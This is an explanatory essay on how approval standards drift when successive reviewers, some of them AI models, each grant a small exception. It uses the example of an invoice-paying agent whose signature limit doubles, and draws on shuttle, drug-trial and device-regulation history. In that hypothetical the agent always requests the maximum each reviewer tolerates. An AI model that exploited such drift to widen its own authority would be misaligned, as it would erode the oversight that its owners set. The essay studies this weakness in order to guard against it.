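# How oversight standards loosen across a succession of reviewers

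## Reviewers, rulings and the standard they apply

Organisations that run a hazardous or costly programme for years usually give someone the power to refuse its next step. The people with that power change while the programme continues. Each of them may approve something slightly outside the written limit, for a reason most colleagues would accept, and after enough of these approvals the programme can be operating far from the limit. *Drift* occurs when the standard in use moves away from the *original standard*, the written limit in force before anyone granted an exception, without anyone deciding to change it. The best-known cases come from spaceflight. The supervision of AI agents is a newer setting, where requests can arrive at any hour and some reviewers are themselves AI models.

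### What an agent is and who approves its actions

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal in plain language and pursues it over many steps using software tools. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an agent as a language model that turns the goal into a plan and an action layer that carries out the plan through files, databases, websites and other connected services. Whoever sets the goal leaves some decisions about method to the agent. The agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or execute a good plan wrongly, so builders commonly add checkpoints where it stops and waits for permission.

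A *reviewer* is the person or model that gives or refuses permission, and a *ruling* is a reviewer's recorded decision on a single request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on much the same arrangement, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A ruling can also change the request. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

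Developers have usually built agents to finish a task and reset. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey agents that keep preferences, open commitments, credentials or permissions from one task to the next. Such an agent need not run continuously. One of their examples is a customer-support agent that carries a single case through many sessions and operators. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish between the memory of a conversation, a task record that the agent can resume, and durable authority. An agent can therefore lose all trace of the conversation in which a reviewer granted a permission and still hold the permission, possibly after the reviewer has left the company.

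*Rotation* is the replacement of one reviewer by another while the agent continues, and it is common in ordinary office work. An agent that works at night needs a reviewer on the night shift, and companies bring in contractors to cover for staff on leave. Approval software makes the handover easy. Microsoft's *Introducing agent flows* lists delegation for approvers who are unavailable, and one setting in Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* gives the decision to whoever responds first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, suggests adding reviewers when requests pile up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotation to protect attention, because people who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

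Some reviewers are models. In Microsoft's system, a company can insert an AI stage that takes written instructions and supporting documents and returns Approve or Reject with a rationale. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a second Codex agent decides whether a boundary-crossing action should run. OpenAI states that this reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request. Models do not ordinarily retain anything from one call to the next. Anthropic documents its Messages interface as stateless by default, so the calling software has to send the full conversation with every request. A model reviewer of this sort has access to earlier rulings, even one made a minute before, only if someone has set up the software to include them.

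### Three exceptions to a $1,000 rule

Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The original standard is a sentence in the finance policy that requires a person to sign off on any invoice above $1,000 before the agent pays it. Real systems have similar rules. The worked example in Microsoft's documentation sends expenses above $5,000 to a manager and lets smaller ones through with only an AI stage's approval.

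In March the office cleaners raise their monthly bill from $980 to $1,040. The agent asks whether it may go on paying the bill without a signature. An accounts clerk reasons that there is a contract, the amount is the same every month, and a signature would be a formality. She gives the agent permission to pay recurring bills of up to $1,200 under a signed contract.

In July a contractor is filling in for the clerk. The agent asks for similar treatment for one-off orders from existing suppliers, up to $1,500, if the invoice matches a purchase order. The contractor checks what the agent may already do and finds the $1,200 permission. He reasons that a purchase order is as good as a contract, because either way somebody in the company has already agreed to spend the money, and he approves the request.

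In October, at two in the morning, an invoice for $1,900 arrives from a new supplier. It matches a purchase order and carries a 2% discount that lapses at six. A model reviewer receives the invoice, the order and the list of current permissions. The amount is not far above $1,500, and waiting would cost the company $38. The model approves, and extends the permission to $2,000 for any invoice with a matching order on which delay would forfeit a discount. (Processing outside business hours and early-payment savings are two of the benefits that Microsoft advertised when it introduced AI approvals.)

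A colleague who checked any one of these rulings would probably let it stand. Together, though, they doubled the largest sum the agent can pay without a signature and dropped the condition that the company already know the supplier. The finance policy still sets the limit at $1,000. None of the three rulings needed to change it, since the clerk could have complied by signing the $1,040 bill each month. Because they waived the signature, they are *lenient rulings*, meaning approvals that the original standard, correctly applied, would have refused.

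| Ruling | Original standard | Baseline for the ruling | Standard in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, March | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 for contract bills |
| Contractor, July | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,500 with a purchase order |
| Model, October | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 if a discount would lapse |

The *baseline* is whatever a reviewer actually compares a new request with. The clerk compared hers with the policy, the contractor compared his with the clerk's permission, and the model compared its with the contractor's. The standard in use is the limit that currently determines whether a payment goes through without human involvement. By October, that limit no longer matched the policy at all.

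With some invoice software, a past exception could count in favour of the next one before any reviewer has looked at it. Forrester's *Top agentic AI use cases for AP automation in 2026* reports that agents can now propose how to resolve a problem invoice based on historical outcomes, and route only the truly ambiguous cases for approval. An agent's current permissions are also poor evidence of what the company wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, distinguishes what an agent's permissions technically allow from what the user intended, and cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

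Drift in this sense does not imply that the result is better or worse. Perhaps $1,000 was too low, and a finance director who reviewed the figures would choose $2,000. But she has not done so, and nobody has compared the cost of signatures with the cost of a fraudulent invoice.

### Four explanations for one log

The finance director opens the *decision log*, the record of requests, rulings, reasons and reviewers over time. She finds that the agent paid ten invoices above $1,000 without a signature in April and forty in November. She can't tell from these counts alone whether the reviewers have relaxed.

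The agent's behaviour may have changed. If it has begun to label one-off repairs as recurring work, more invoices fall within the clerk's permission without any reviewer ruling differently. A new underlying model or new instructions could cause this overnight.

The count can also climb because suppliers raise their prices and thirty contracts go from $950 a month to $1,050, even though the agent and the reviewers do exactly what they did in April. The type and difficulty of the requests that reach reviewers in a given period is called the *case mix*, and it can shift for reasons unrelated to how strict anyone is.

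The reviewers may have grown more lenient, as they did in the story. The sign of this is that they would refuse a request in April but approve the same request, on the same facts, in November.

Somebody can also change a rule deliberately, in which case the change has an author, a date and a stated reason. If the director had issued a new policy in June with a limit of $2,000, after looking at fraud losses and staff time, an $1,800 payment without a signature would comply with it. The three exceptions came from three different people, none of whom meant to double the limit.

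Only growing leniency among reviewers is drift, and each explanation calls for a different response. Retraining reviewers won't stop an agent from mislabeling repairs, and tightening the rules because prices rose would punish people for inflation. More than one explanation can be true at once. Drift can also lead to a formal rule, when a manager writes a new policy just to match what the agent already does.

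### Normalization of deviance

*Normalization of deviance* is the process by which people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from a standard as normal. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of the NASA decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explained that NASA's first decision to accept a risk set a numerical standard, which became a precedent for later decisions after a successful flight. She called the outcome "an incremental descent into poor judgment". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the report on the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 echoed the findings about Challenger.

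The process can occur without rule-breaking or bad intent, which surprised Vaughan. She had picked Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct and chose three of the most controversial alleged rule violations for close study. More than a year into the project, she discovered that these actions complied with NASA's rules. Part of the confusion came from the word *waiver*. Members of the presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it meant that managers had ignored a requirement, but at NASA a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception after an extra review. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage of the book saying that managers and engineers together "developed a definition of the situation that allowed them to carry on" in the years before the accident, so managers had not simply overruled their engineers.

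The invoice reviewers fit this description, since all three used the approval procedure as its designers intended and had a reason to record. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI systems. They argue that because the process works through rule-following, new rules and compliance checks are unlikely to stop it on their own. That seems right, but their historical evidence consists of three famous disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them fully, and presidential commissions do not investigate exceptions that did no harm. They concede that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

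Small exceptions granted by successive reviewers don't necessarily add up. A strict reviewer in November could withdraw what a generous one granted in July, and over a year the errors in both directions might roughly cancel. For the standard to change much, most rulings have to shift it in the same direction, or permissions have to be harder to withdraw than to grant.

The clerk, the contractor and the model each dealt with one request and with the permissions as they stood that day. The doubling is visible only through *trend-level review*, which examines the whole sequence of rulings rather than just the next request. Knowing about the separate incidents is not enough. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the recurring damage to the shuttle's seals, but that the organisation's structure affected how information travelled and how people interpreted it, and so hid how serious the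 problem was. She called this structural secrecy. Trend-level review also requires a record, which many teams that use agents do not keep. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what the agent did.

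## How each approval becomes the next baseline

In the invoice example, the limit rose by 20%, then 25%, then 33%. Steps of that size are fairly easy to notice, and a finance director who saw the October ruling might have objected. A series of much smaller steps can raise the limit just as far, as long as each reviewer compares the request with the last approval.

### A tolerance with no total

Suppose a reviewer approves any request that exceeds the last approved level by no more than 2%, reasoning that nobody should hold up a payment over so little. The agent starts from the finance policy's $1,000 limit and always asks for the most the reviewer will allow. The first approval raises the limit to $1,020, the second to $1,040.40, the tenth to about $1,219 and the 35th to $1,999.89. A colleague who rechecked all 35 approvals against the reviewer's 2% test would find no mistake.

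If the starting level is B and the tolerance is t, the limit after n approvals at the full tolerance is B × (1 + t)ⁿ. This has no upper bound: name any sum, and some number of approvals exceeds it. A reviewer who tolerates only 1% delays the doubling to the 70th approval, and one who tolerates 5% allows it at the 15th. With a fixed tolerance of $20 the doubling takes 50 approvals and growth is slower from then on, but it still never stops. (If every reviewer went back to the $1,000 in the policy, a 2% tolerance would never allow more than $1,020.)

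The limit rises with the number of approvals, however long they take. A committee that reconsiders the limit once a year needs 35 years to double it, while an agent that files one request every working day doubles it in seven weeks.

The model assumes that every request uses the whole tolerance, but some real requests will be smaller. How much these slow the baseline's rise depends on what the reviewer looks at. A $900 invoice lowers the baseline if he looks at the last payment anyone approved. If he looks at the list of current permissions instead, as the contractor did in July, the highest approval so far remains the baseline.

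In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article in the Harvard Law Review, the law professor Eugene Volokh offers a reason why a sensible reviewer might tolerate small changes. He asks when someone who doesn't much mind decision A should oppose it anyway because it may lead other people to adopt decision B, which that person strongly opposes. One route from A to B is what Volokh calls small change tolerance. People have limited time, so they reasonably ignore changes that look minor, and anyone who fights one risks looking petty or extreme. A proposal that would meet resistance from the original position may therefore meet none once A is in place and B is only a little further on.

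The October ruling fits this well. If someone had proposed in February that the agent pay unfamiliar suppliers up to $2,000 without a signature, the finance director would probably have asked questions. By October, the same proposal raised an existing limit by $500. Volokh was writing about legislatures, courts and voters, and he treats the slippery slope as a risk to judge case by case, since many first steps aren't followed by others. Still, his argument suggests that telling reviewers to be more careful will have a limited effect, because a 2% difference usually isn't worth a reviewer's time.

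### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Many reviewers do not want to loosen anything. Suppose each one tries to leave the limit unchanged but misjudges it. The error is as likely to be strict as lenient, and its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is s.

If every ruling moves the baseline by the amount of its error, the errors partly cancel. When the errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their variances add, so the variance after n rulings is n × s² and the typical distance from the original standard is s × √n. If s is $10, the limit is typically about $100 from the policy after a hundred rulings, and it is as likely to be below as above.

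Now suppose that only lenient errors become precedents. A mistaken approval raises the limit for the next reviewer, but a mistaken refusal leaves it unchanged because it creates no permission. If the errors follow a normal distribution, half of them are lenient, and the average lenient error is about 0.8s. The limit therefore rises by about 0.4s per ruling on average (exactly s divided by the square root of 2π). After a hundred rulings, it has risen by about $400, give or take $60.

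| Rulings | Every error moves the baseline: typical distance, either way | Only lenient errors move it: expected rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3s | 4s |
| 100 | 10s | 40s |
| 1,000 | 32s | 400s |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they rest on the strong assumptions that the errors are independent, that their typical size stays the same, and that nobody ever goes back to the original standard. If half of the strict errors also become precedents, the expected rise after a hundred rulings is 20s instead of 40s. If all of them do, but the reviewers share a lean towards approval of a tenth of s per ruling, the lean alone adds 10s over a hundred rulings. A single model that makes every ruling could easily have such a lean, since it may repeat the same misjudgement whenever it receives a similar request.

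The one-way rise slows in proportion to reviewers' accuracy. It disappears, at least on average, if strict rulings have the same lasting effect as lenient ones.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

The closest formal study of this process comes from drug testing. When an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, investigators usually can't justify giving trial patients a placebo, so they test the new drug against the existing one. They may accept slightly lower effectiveness if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than a margin the investigators set in advance. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) uses C for the effect of the existing drug, T for the effect of the new one and M for the margin. The trial succeeds if it shows that C − T is less than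 M.

M corresponds to the reviewer's tolerance. If a slightly inferior drug passes and becomes the comparison in the next trial, the losses can add up over repeated rounds until the comparison drug is no better than a placebo. D'Agostino and colleagues call this "biocreep" (also written "bio-creep"). They thought it was a real possibility but "easy to address" as long as investigators always test against the best drug available.

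Their paper also describes a tolerance that widened as the baseline got worse. For trials of anti-infective drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used a margin of 10 percentage points where cure rates were 90% or more, 15 points between 80% and 90%, and 20 points at 80% or below. A class of drugs whose cure rate slipped from 90% to 80% would have qualified for twice the margin. The FDA abandoned the scale, and an unofficial margin of 10 points took its place, partly out of concern about biocreep. For drugs that cure 70% of patients, tightening the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients a trial needs from about 400 to about 900, and enrolling that many can be practically impossible for rare, serious infections.

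Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials to see how often creep occurs. Each run began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, in which patients on placebo suffered the event under study (death, say) at 1.5 times the rate of treated patients. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each testing a new drug drawn at random from a population of candidates. A new drug passed if the trial showed, with the usual statistical confidence, that it kept at least half of the existing drug's effect. They counted a drug as ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if the placebo rate was lower than the drug's rate. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

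In theory, the rule that a drug must keep half of its comparator's effect is lenient. The effect is measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of a ratio of 1.5 is 1.22, half of that is 1.11, and half again is 1.05. Three approvals in a row that barely met the rule would be enough to get an ineffective drug approved.

In the simulations this rarely happened, as long as each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. In seven of the nine populations of candidate drugs, at most 1.1% of runs included the approval of an ineffective drug. The figures were 4.5% and 6% in the other two populations, which had the weakest candidates. In the case described in most detail, the effect of the standard drug tended to rise and fall, and its median after all eleven trials was still 1.5.

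The design of the trials explains much of this. Doubt counts against the applicant, so a drug exactly on the margin should pass only about one trial in 40. In the detailed case, drugs that should have failed passed about one trial in 19. A new drug also replaced the old standard only if its estimated effect was higher. The invoice reviewers had neither protection, since they approved requests without evidence about fraud, and the latest permission became the baseline whether or not it was an improvement.

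Creep became common when the researchers stopped assuming that a drug's effect stays constant. They instead supposed that all the drugs work in some patients and have no effect in the rest, and let the share of responsive patients change between trials. The table gives the highest rates that Everson-Stewart and Emerson found for trials that stopped after 100 events.

| Conditions | Runs that approved an ineffective drug | Runs that approved a harmful drug |
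|---|---|---|
| Drug effects stay constant | up to 6% | up to 1% |
| Share of responsive patients varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
| Share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| Share falls steadily, and the analysis treats the old drug's estimated effect as exact | up to 48% | up to 36% |

Larger trials helped much less once the share of responsive patients was falling. With 500 events per trial, an ineffective drug was still approved in up to 10.2% of runs, compared with 1% when effects were constant. This is because investigators estimate the new drug's benefit without testing it against a placebo. They add its advantage over the existing drug, measured in the current trial, to the existing drug's advantage over placebo, measured in earlier trials. If the existing drug has become less effective, the second figure is too high, and a larger current trial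 cannot correct it.

The July ruling on purchase orders has the same weakness. If another team later lets software generate the orders automatically, an order no longer proves that anybody agreed to the spending, but the July permission and the October permission built on it remain in effect.

One variation is even closer to the invoice case. In most of the simulations, the candidates came from the same population whatever the current standard was. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried centring the candidates slightly below the current standard, with the share of responsive patients still falling. In one setting, this raised the share of runs with an ineffective approval from zero to 23% even with the correct analysis, and from zero to 44% with the faulty one. Reviewers face the same situation when an agent uses the last approval as the starting point for its next request.

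In the setting the researchers examined for causes, an ineffective drug was approved in 19 runs in 1,000, never before the fifth trial and typically around the ninth. In those runs, the first trial had overstated the first drug's effect by more than usual, which made every later comparison easier to pass. Those runs also had more approvals, 6.9 on average against 3.6 in the others.

The risk of creep depends on what counts as creep. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, studied situations in which a drug does harm if it is meaningfully less effective than the best one available, as with antibiotics for pneumonia. By that measure, the risk could be great even when effects stayed constant. They also found that how investigators choose the comparison drug affects the risk, whereas Everson-Stewart and Emerson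 had found that picking the easiest available comparison made almost no difference. The two results are compatible, because a chain of trials can lose a good part of a drug's benefit long before it reaches a drug no better than a placebo. Similarly, in the invoice example, a check for fraudulent payments could find none even though the limit had already doubled.

Careless trials bias the result toward finding the new drug non-inferior. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment and the investigators still count them in their original group, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Mixing the groups makes the two drugs look more alike, which makes the new drug more likely to pass. This is a practical source of the one-way errors in the calculation above.

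Evidence that creep has happened to real drugs is weaker. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that margins do not prevent treatment effects from declining on average. Creep requires an average loss per trial, but such a loss doesn't show that declines accumulated from one drug to the next. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, warns that small losses may go undetected across generations of drugs and recommends tying margins partly to the original placebo data. It describes a risk for a class with several similar drugs and doesn't report an actual decline.

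### Devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

US regulators of medical devices come closer to judging each product only against the last one approved. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to products sold before the governing law of 1976.

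*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain back to its beginning, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with the ASR XL, a metal hip socket made by DePuy, which received clearance in July 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide.

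A drug chain at least starts with a placebo-controlled trial, but many of the devices in these chains were never assessed for safety or effectiveness, so a finding of equivalence meant only that the FDA considered the new device no worse than its predicate. As Redberg explained in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), manufacturers could still claim equivalence to a device that had been recalled from the market, unless the FDA had formally removed it or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded. A mistaken approval could therefore go on supporting new ones, as in the calculation where only lenient errors last.

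The exemption from clinical testing was supposed to be temporary. Congress intended high-risk devices to go through *premarket approval*, the only route that requires clinical data, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for this change. Ardaugh and colleagues note that 19 types of high-risk device could still use 510(k) in December 2012.

A long ancestry is not in itself a sign of decline, because any product that manufacturers have revised for decades will have one. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 74 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors each, over about seven generations, with a maximum of 165. The hip study began with a device already known to have failed, and a single bad design decision near the end of the chain could have produced the same failure rate as many small ones. The study does establish that, across a history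 of 95 devices, the rules never required anyone to test the ASR XL in patients. Long chains are also hard to check afterwards. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, observes that "daisy-chaining" predicates can quickly make it difficult to work out how anyone established a device's equivalence.

The FDA closed the route for metal-on-metal total hips in February 2016, with an order that required their makers to apply for premarket approval. For 510(k) in general, it issued a draft of *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). As Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, summarises the draft, manufacturers should prefer predicates that:

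- gained clearance on the basis of well-established methods
- meet or exceed expected safety and performance
- have no unresolved safety problems of certain kinds related to use or design
- have had no design-related recall

This resembles D'Agostino and colleagues' advice to use the best comparison drug. It improves the choice of baseline but still allows the baseline to change. The recommendations are also non-binding, and the document appears as "Under Construction" on a later FDA list of planned guidance.

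The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the same 510(k) procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices that contained no AI. In radiology especially, the software's task often changed along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

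The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, which Innolitics reproduces, allows an AI device to be compared with a non-AI predicate if the two have the same intended use and the AI device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. These rules limit how far one step can go, but they cover the combined effect of several steps less fully. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a study of the devices authorised in 2024, found that the predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. At that rate, a product line passes through four or five generations in a decade.

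Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components. That could mean the devices are safe, but faults in such software are hard to see in use. The FDA made this point in April 2026, when it refused a petition to conditionally exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency noted that a physician reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

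The petition would have let a past clearance substitute for review of later devices. The FDA rejected that reasoning, writing that a finding that one device matches its predicate does not automatically show that the manufacturer's methods will suit future devices. Its own records supported this. For one type of diagnostic software, the agency had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many of the manufacturers had already won clearance for a similar product. The holds show that reviewers were doing more than checking each device's resemblance to the last, which is a reason not to assume that standards loosen along every chain of 510(k) clearances.

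### When step-by-step relaxation is learning

Gradual relaxation is also how careful organisations find out what is safe. People who write an original standard often know little about the activity and set the limit low on purpose. A company that raises its limit to $1,200 before trying $2,000 risks less than one that goes straight to $2,000, and if it never raises the limit, it will keep requiring signatures that may protect nothing. Comparison with the last approval can even raise standards. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson drew candidate drugs from a population that varied widely, with some far better than the first drug, the approved drugs improved over the series. A rule that held every trial to a very strict margin would have kept some useful drugs off the market.

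This objection is right that the size and direction of the steps can't show whether an organisation is learning or drifting, since one would expect a log of small, successive relaxations in either case. The difference lies in what people found out between steps and whether anyone accepted the total relaxation.

The larger step counts as learning only if somebody has evidence about it, and the absence of trouble so far is usually weak evidence. Suppose the agent has made 35 payments under the loosened rules, one after each approval, and none was fraudulent. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a true fraud rate as high as about 8%, or one payment in twelve (solving (1 − p)³⁵ = 0.05 for the fraud rate p). Even this estimate is too favourable, because it treats all 35 payments as alike. In the 2% model only the last payment was close to $2,000, so the company has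 a fair amount of experience with payments a little over $1,000 but almost none with payments of the size it now permits.

The evidence also has to be able to count against the applicant. A non-inferiority trial can fail, and the FDA's queries can delay a device for months. But a fraudulent invoice may go undiscovered until the real supplier complains about not being paid, and by then reviewers could have approved several more increases because the record looked clean.

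Accepting the total increase requires asking whether the company, knowing what it knows today, would raise the limit from $1,000 to $2,000 in one step. None of the three invoice reviewers had to answer that question. If the finance director would approve the single step and can support her decision with reasons and evidence, how the limit reached $2,000 matters less. If she would not approve it, the small size of each step doesn't justify the total.

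The FDA can authorise part of the total change in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer specifies the updates it expects to make to an algorithm. The agency recommended such plans to the manufacturer behind the rejected petition. They are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A finance director could similarly allow reviewers in March to raise the limit as far as $1,500 for known suppliers while fraud losses stay below a stated amount. The clerk and the contractor could then have made the same decisions, but the $1,900 invoice from a new supplier would have waited for her decision, at a cost of $38.

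## What passes from one reviewer to the next, and what rotation changes

The contractor who filled in for the clerk in July found a $1,200 permission on the agent's list, but not the clerk's reason for granting it. The clerk had granted it with a monthly cleaning bill in mind. A contract fixed the amount of that bill, so a wrong figure would stand out. The contractor extended the permission to purchase orders, including one-off orders that have no usual amount to compare with. He might have refused to do so if he had known the clerk's reason. Rotation brought in someone who wasn't yet used to the exception, but it also removed the only person who knew the reason for it.

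### What a new reviewer inherits

A new reviewer normally receives the written rules and the permissions in force. The reviewer may also read past rulings, if the software keeps them and there is time. The reviewer learns the rest from colleagues, by noticing which requests they question and which they approve in a few seconds. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif observe that a group passes its norms to a new member in their current form, so the newcomer does not receive the earlier versions.

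A reviewer's doubts and refusals tend to get left out at a handover. Suppose the clerk doubted the $1,200 permission and planned to review it again in June, and that in May she refused two requests from the agent to pay one-off orders without a signature. A list of current permissions would show neither her doubts nor her refusals, so in July the contractor would approve the kind of payment she had refused, without knowing he was overruling her. This is one way lenient rulings become precedents and strict ones disappear, as the accumulation model in the previous section assumed.

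The number of earlier exceptions is also easy to lose. The model reviewer in October was the third to stretch the limit, but the list entry "$1,500 with a purchase order" looks the same whether $1,500 was the original limit or the result of two exceptions. A reviewer who would readily grant a first exception might hesitate over a third.

### Traditions in the laboratory

Psychologists have recreated this succession on a small scale using the *autokinetic effect*, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. Since the light doesn't move, people can't check their estimates of how far it seemed to move, and those who give their estimates aloud rely heavily on one another.

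Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, used the illusion to plant a false tradition. In one version, three members of a group of four secretly worked for the experimenters and claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People tested without planted members said about 4 inches. After each round of estimates, an unsuspecting newcomer replaced a planted member. Once all the planted members had left, the experimenters kept replacing the others, so newcomers learned the exaggerated figure from people who had themselves learned it from earlier members.

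The exaggeration lasted several rounds after the last planted member left, but it shrank quickly. Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest version might produce a tradition that lasted undiminished, but it didn't. They attributed the decline to each newcomer giving slightly lower estimates than the people already in the room. Small steps again added up to a large change, this time back towards the estimates the group would have given without interference.

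MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted tradition had failed because it was too strange. Left alone, people spread their estimates over about 7 inches, whereas the planted members had kept to a range of one inch. In their own experiment, the planted members used a 7-inch range, giving estimates between 9 and 15 inches in a moderate condition and between 15 and 21 in an extreme one. The participants were male high-school students who didn't know each other. Each of the four members made 30 estimates per generation, and then a newcomer replaced one of them. The planted members were gone after three generations, and the experiment continued for eight more. A third set of groups had no planted members, and their median estimate settled at 4.5 inches.

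| Generation after the last planted member left | Group median, moderate | Group median, extreme | Newcomer's estimates inside the planted range, moderate | Newcomer's estimates inside the planted range, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 16.5 in | 93% | 55% |
| 2 | 10.5 in | 12.5 in | 82% | 23% |
| 4 | 9.5 in | 7.7 in | 70% | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 in | 6.5 in | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 in | 6.0 in | 25% | 0% |

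If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth of these generations had been in a group with a planted member. In the moderate groups, 72% of all estimates still fell in the range the planted members had introduced.

The rate of decay can be calculated from the medians, taking 4.5 inches as the undisturbed level. The moderate exaggeration fell from 6.7 inches to 3.0 over seven replacements, a loss of about 11% each time, or half every six replacements. The extreme exaggeration fell from 12 inches to 1.5, a loss of about 26% each time, or half in a little over two replacements. These rates are rough, since MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition. But the difference between the conditions is large, and from the fourth generation onward the groups that started with the more extreme tradition were closer to the undisturbed level.

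Replacing people can preserve a distorted norm for a while or gradually remove it, and a moderate distortion lasts longer than an extreme one. Turnover may therefore fail to correct drift, because drift tends to produce a standard that looks reasonable to a newcomer. The contractor didn't ask about the agent paying $1,200 without a signature, though he probably would have asked somebody if the amount had been $100,000.

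A more serious difficulty in applying the result to reviewers is that a new reviewer's own impression needn't match the original standard. The newcomers in the dark room brought estimates back down because their own impression of the light was lower than the group's. If most people who join the accounts department think $2,000 is a sensible limit, turnover will wear away the $1,000 rule even if nobody has ever granted an exception.

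A 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif summarise, suggests that newcomers may move a group toward easier procedures. Groups of three played a game in which each member, without communicating, chose a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers would add up to a target. The experimenters gave each first generation either an easy or a complicated procedure for choosing the numbers. They then replaced the members one at a time over 11 generations and told every newcomer which procedure the group used. By the fourth generation, the groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones. The groups with easy procedures kept them to the end, although equally easy alternatives were available.

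Those newcomers had explicit instructions, so a lack of information can't explain the change. The complicated rule took more effort, and successive members found ways to avoid it. A monthly signature on a $1,040 cleaning bill is a similar nuisance. This evidence suggests that turnover corrects practices that have become needlessly burdensome more reliably than ones that have become too lax.

Research on chains of learners has produced a similar pattern. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, the documentation for a ready-made online experiment, describes a study by Kalish and colleagues (2007) in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Over time, the relationship passed along the chain reverted to the learners' prior beliefs. If a company uses one AI model as its reviewer, each call to the model presumably starts with much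 the same opinion about payments, so a long chain of calls could settle on that opinion whatever the policy originally required.

All these tasks were trivial to the people who did them. MacNeil and Sherif stress this limit and note that attitudes people care about, such as political and religious ones, can persist for generations. Ordinary customs also vary in how long they last. Before the Second World War, American enlisted men addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but within a year of the country's entry into the war, an influx of civilian soldiers had nearly ended the habit. English spelling has survived far longer, although it is awkward and many people have tried to reform it. An approval standard could fade quickly or persist, depending on how many people join at once and how much those who stay care about it.

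### One judge who watches a slow change

The usual argument for rotation is that a reviewer who watches behaviour gradually worsen becomes less able to notice the change. A well-known experiment appeared to show this effect, but it is no longer reliable evidence.

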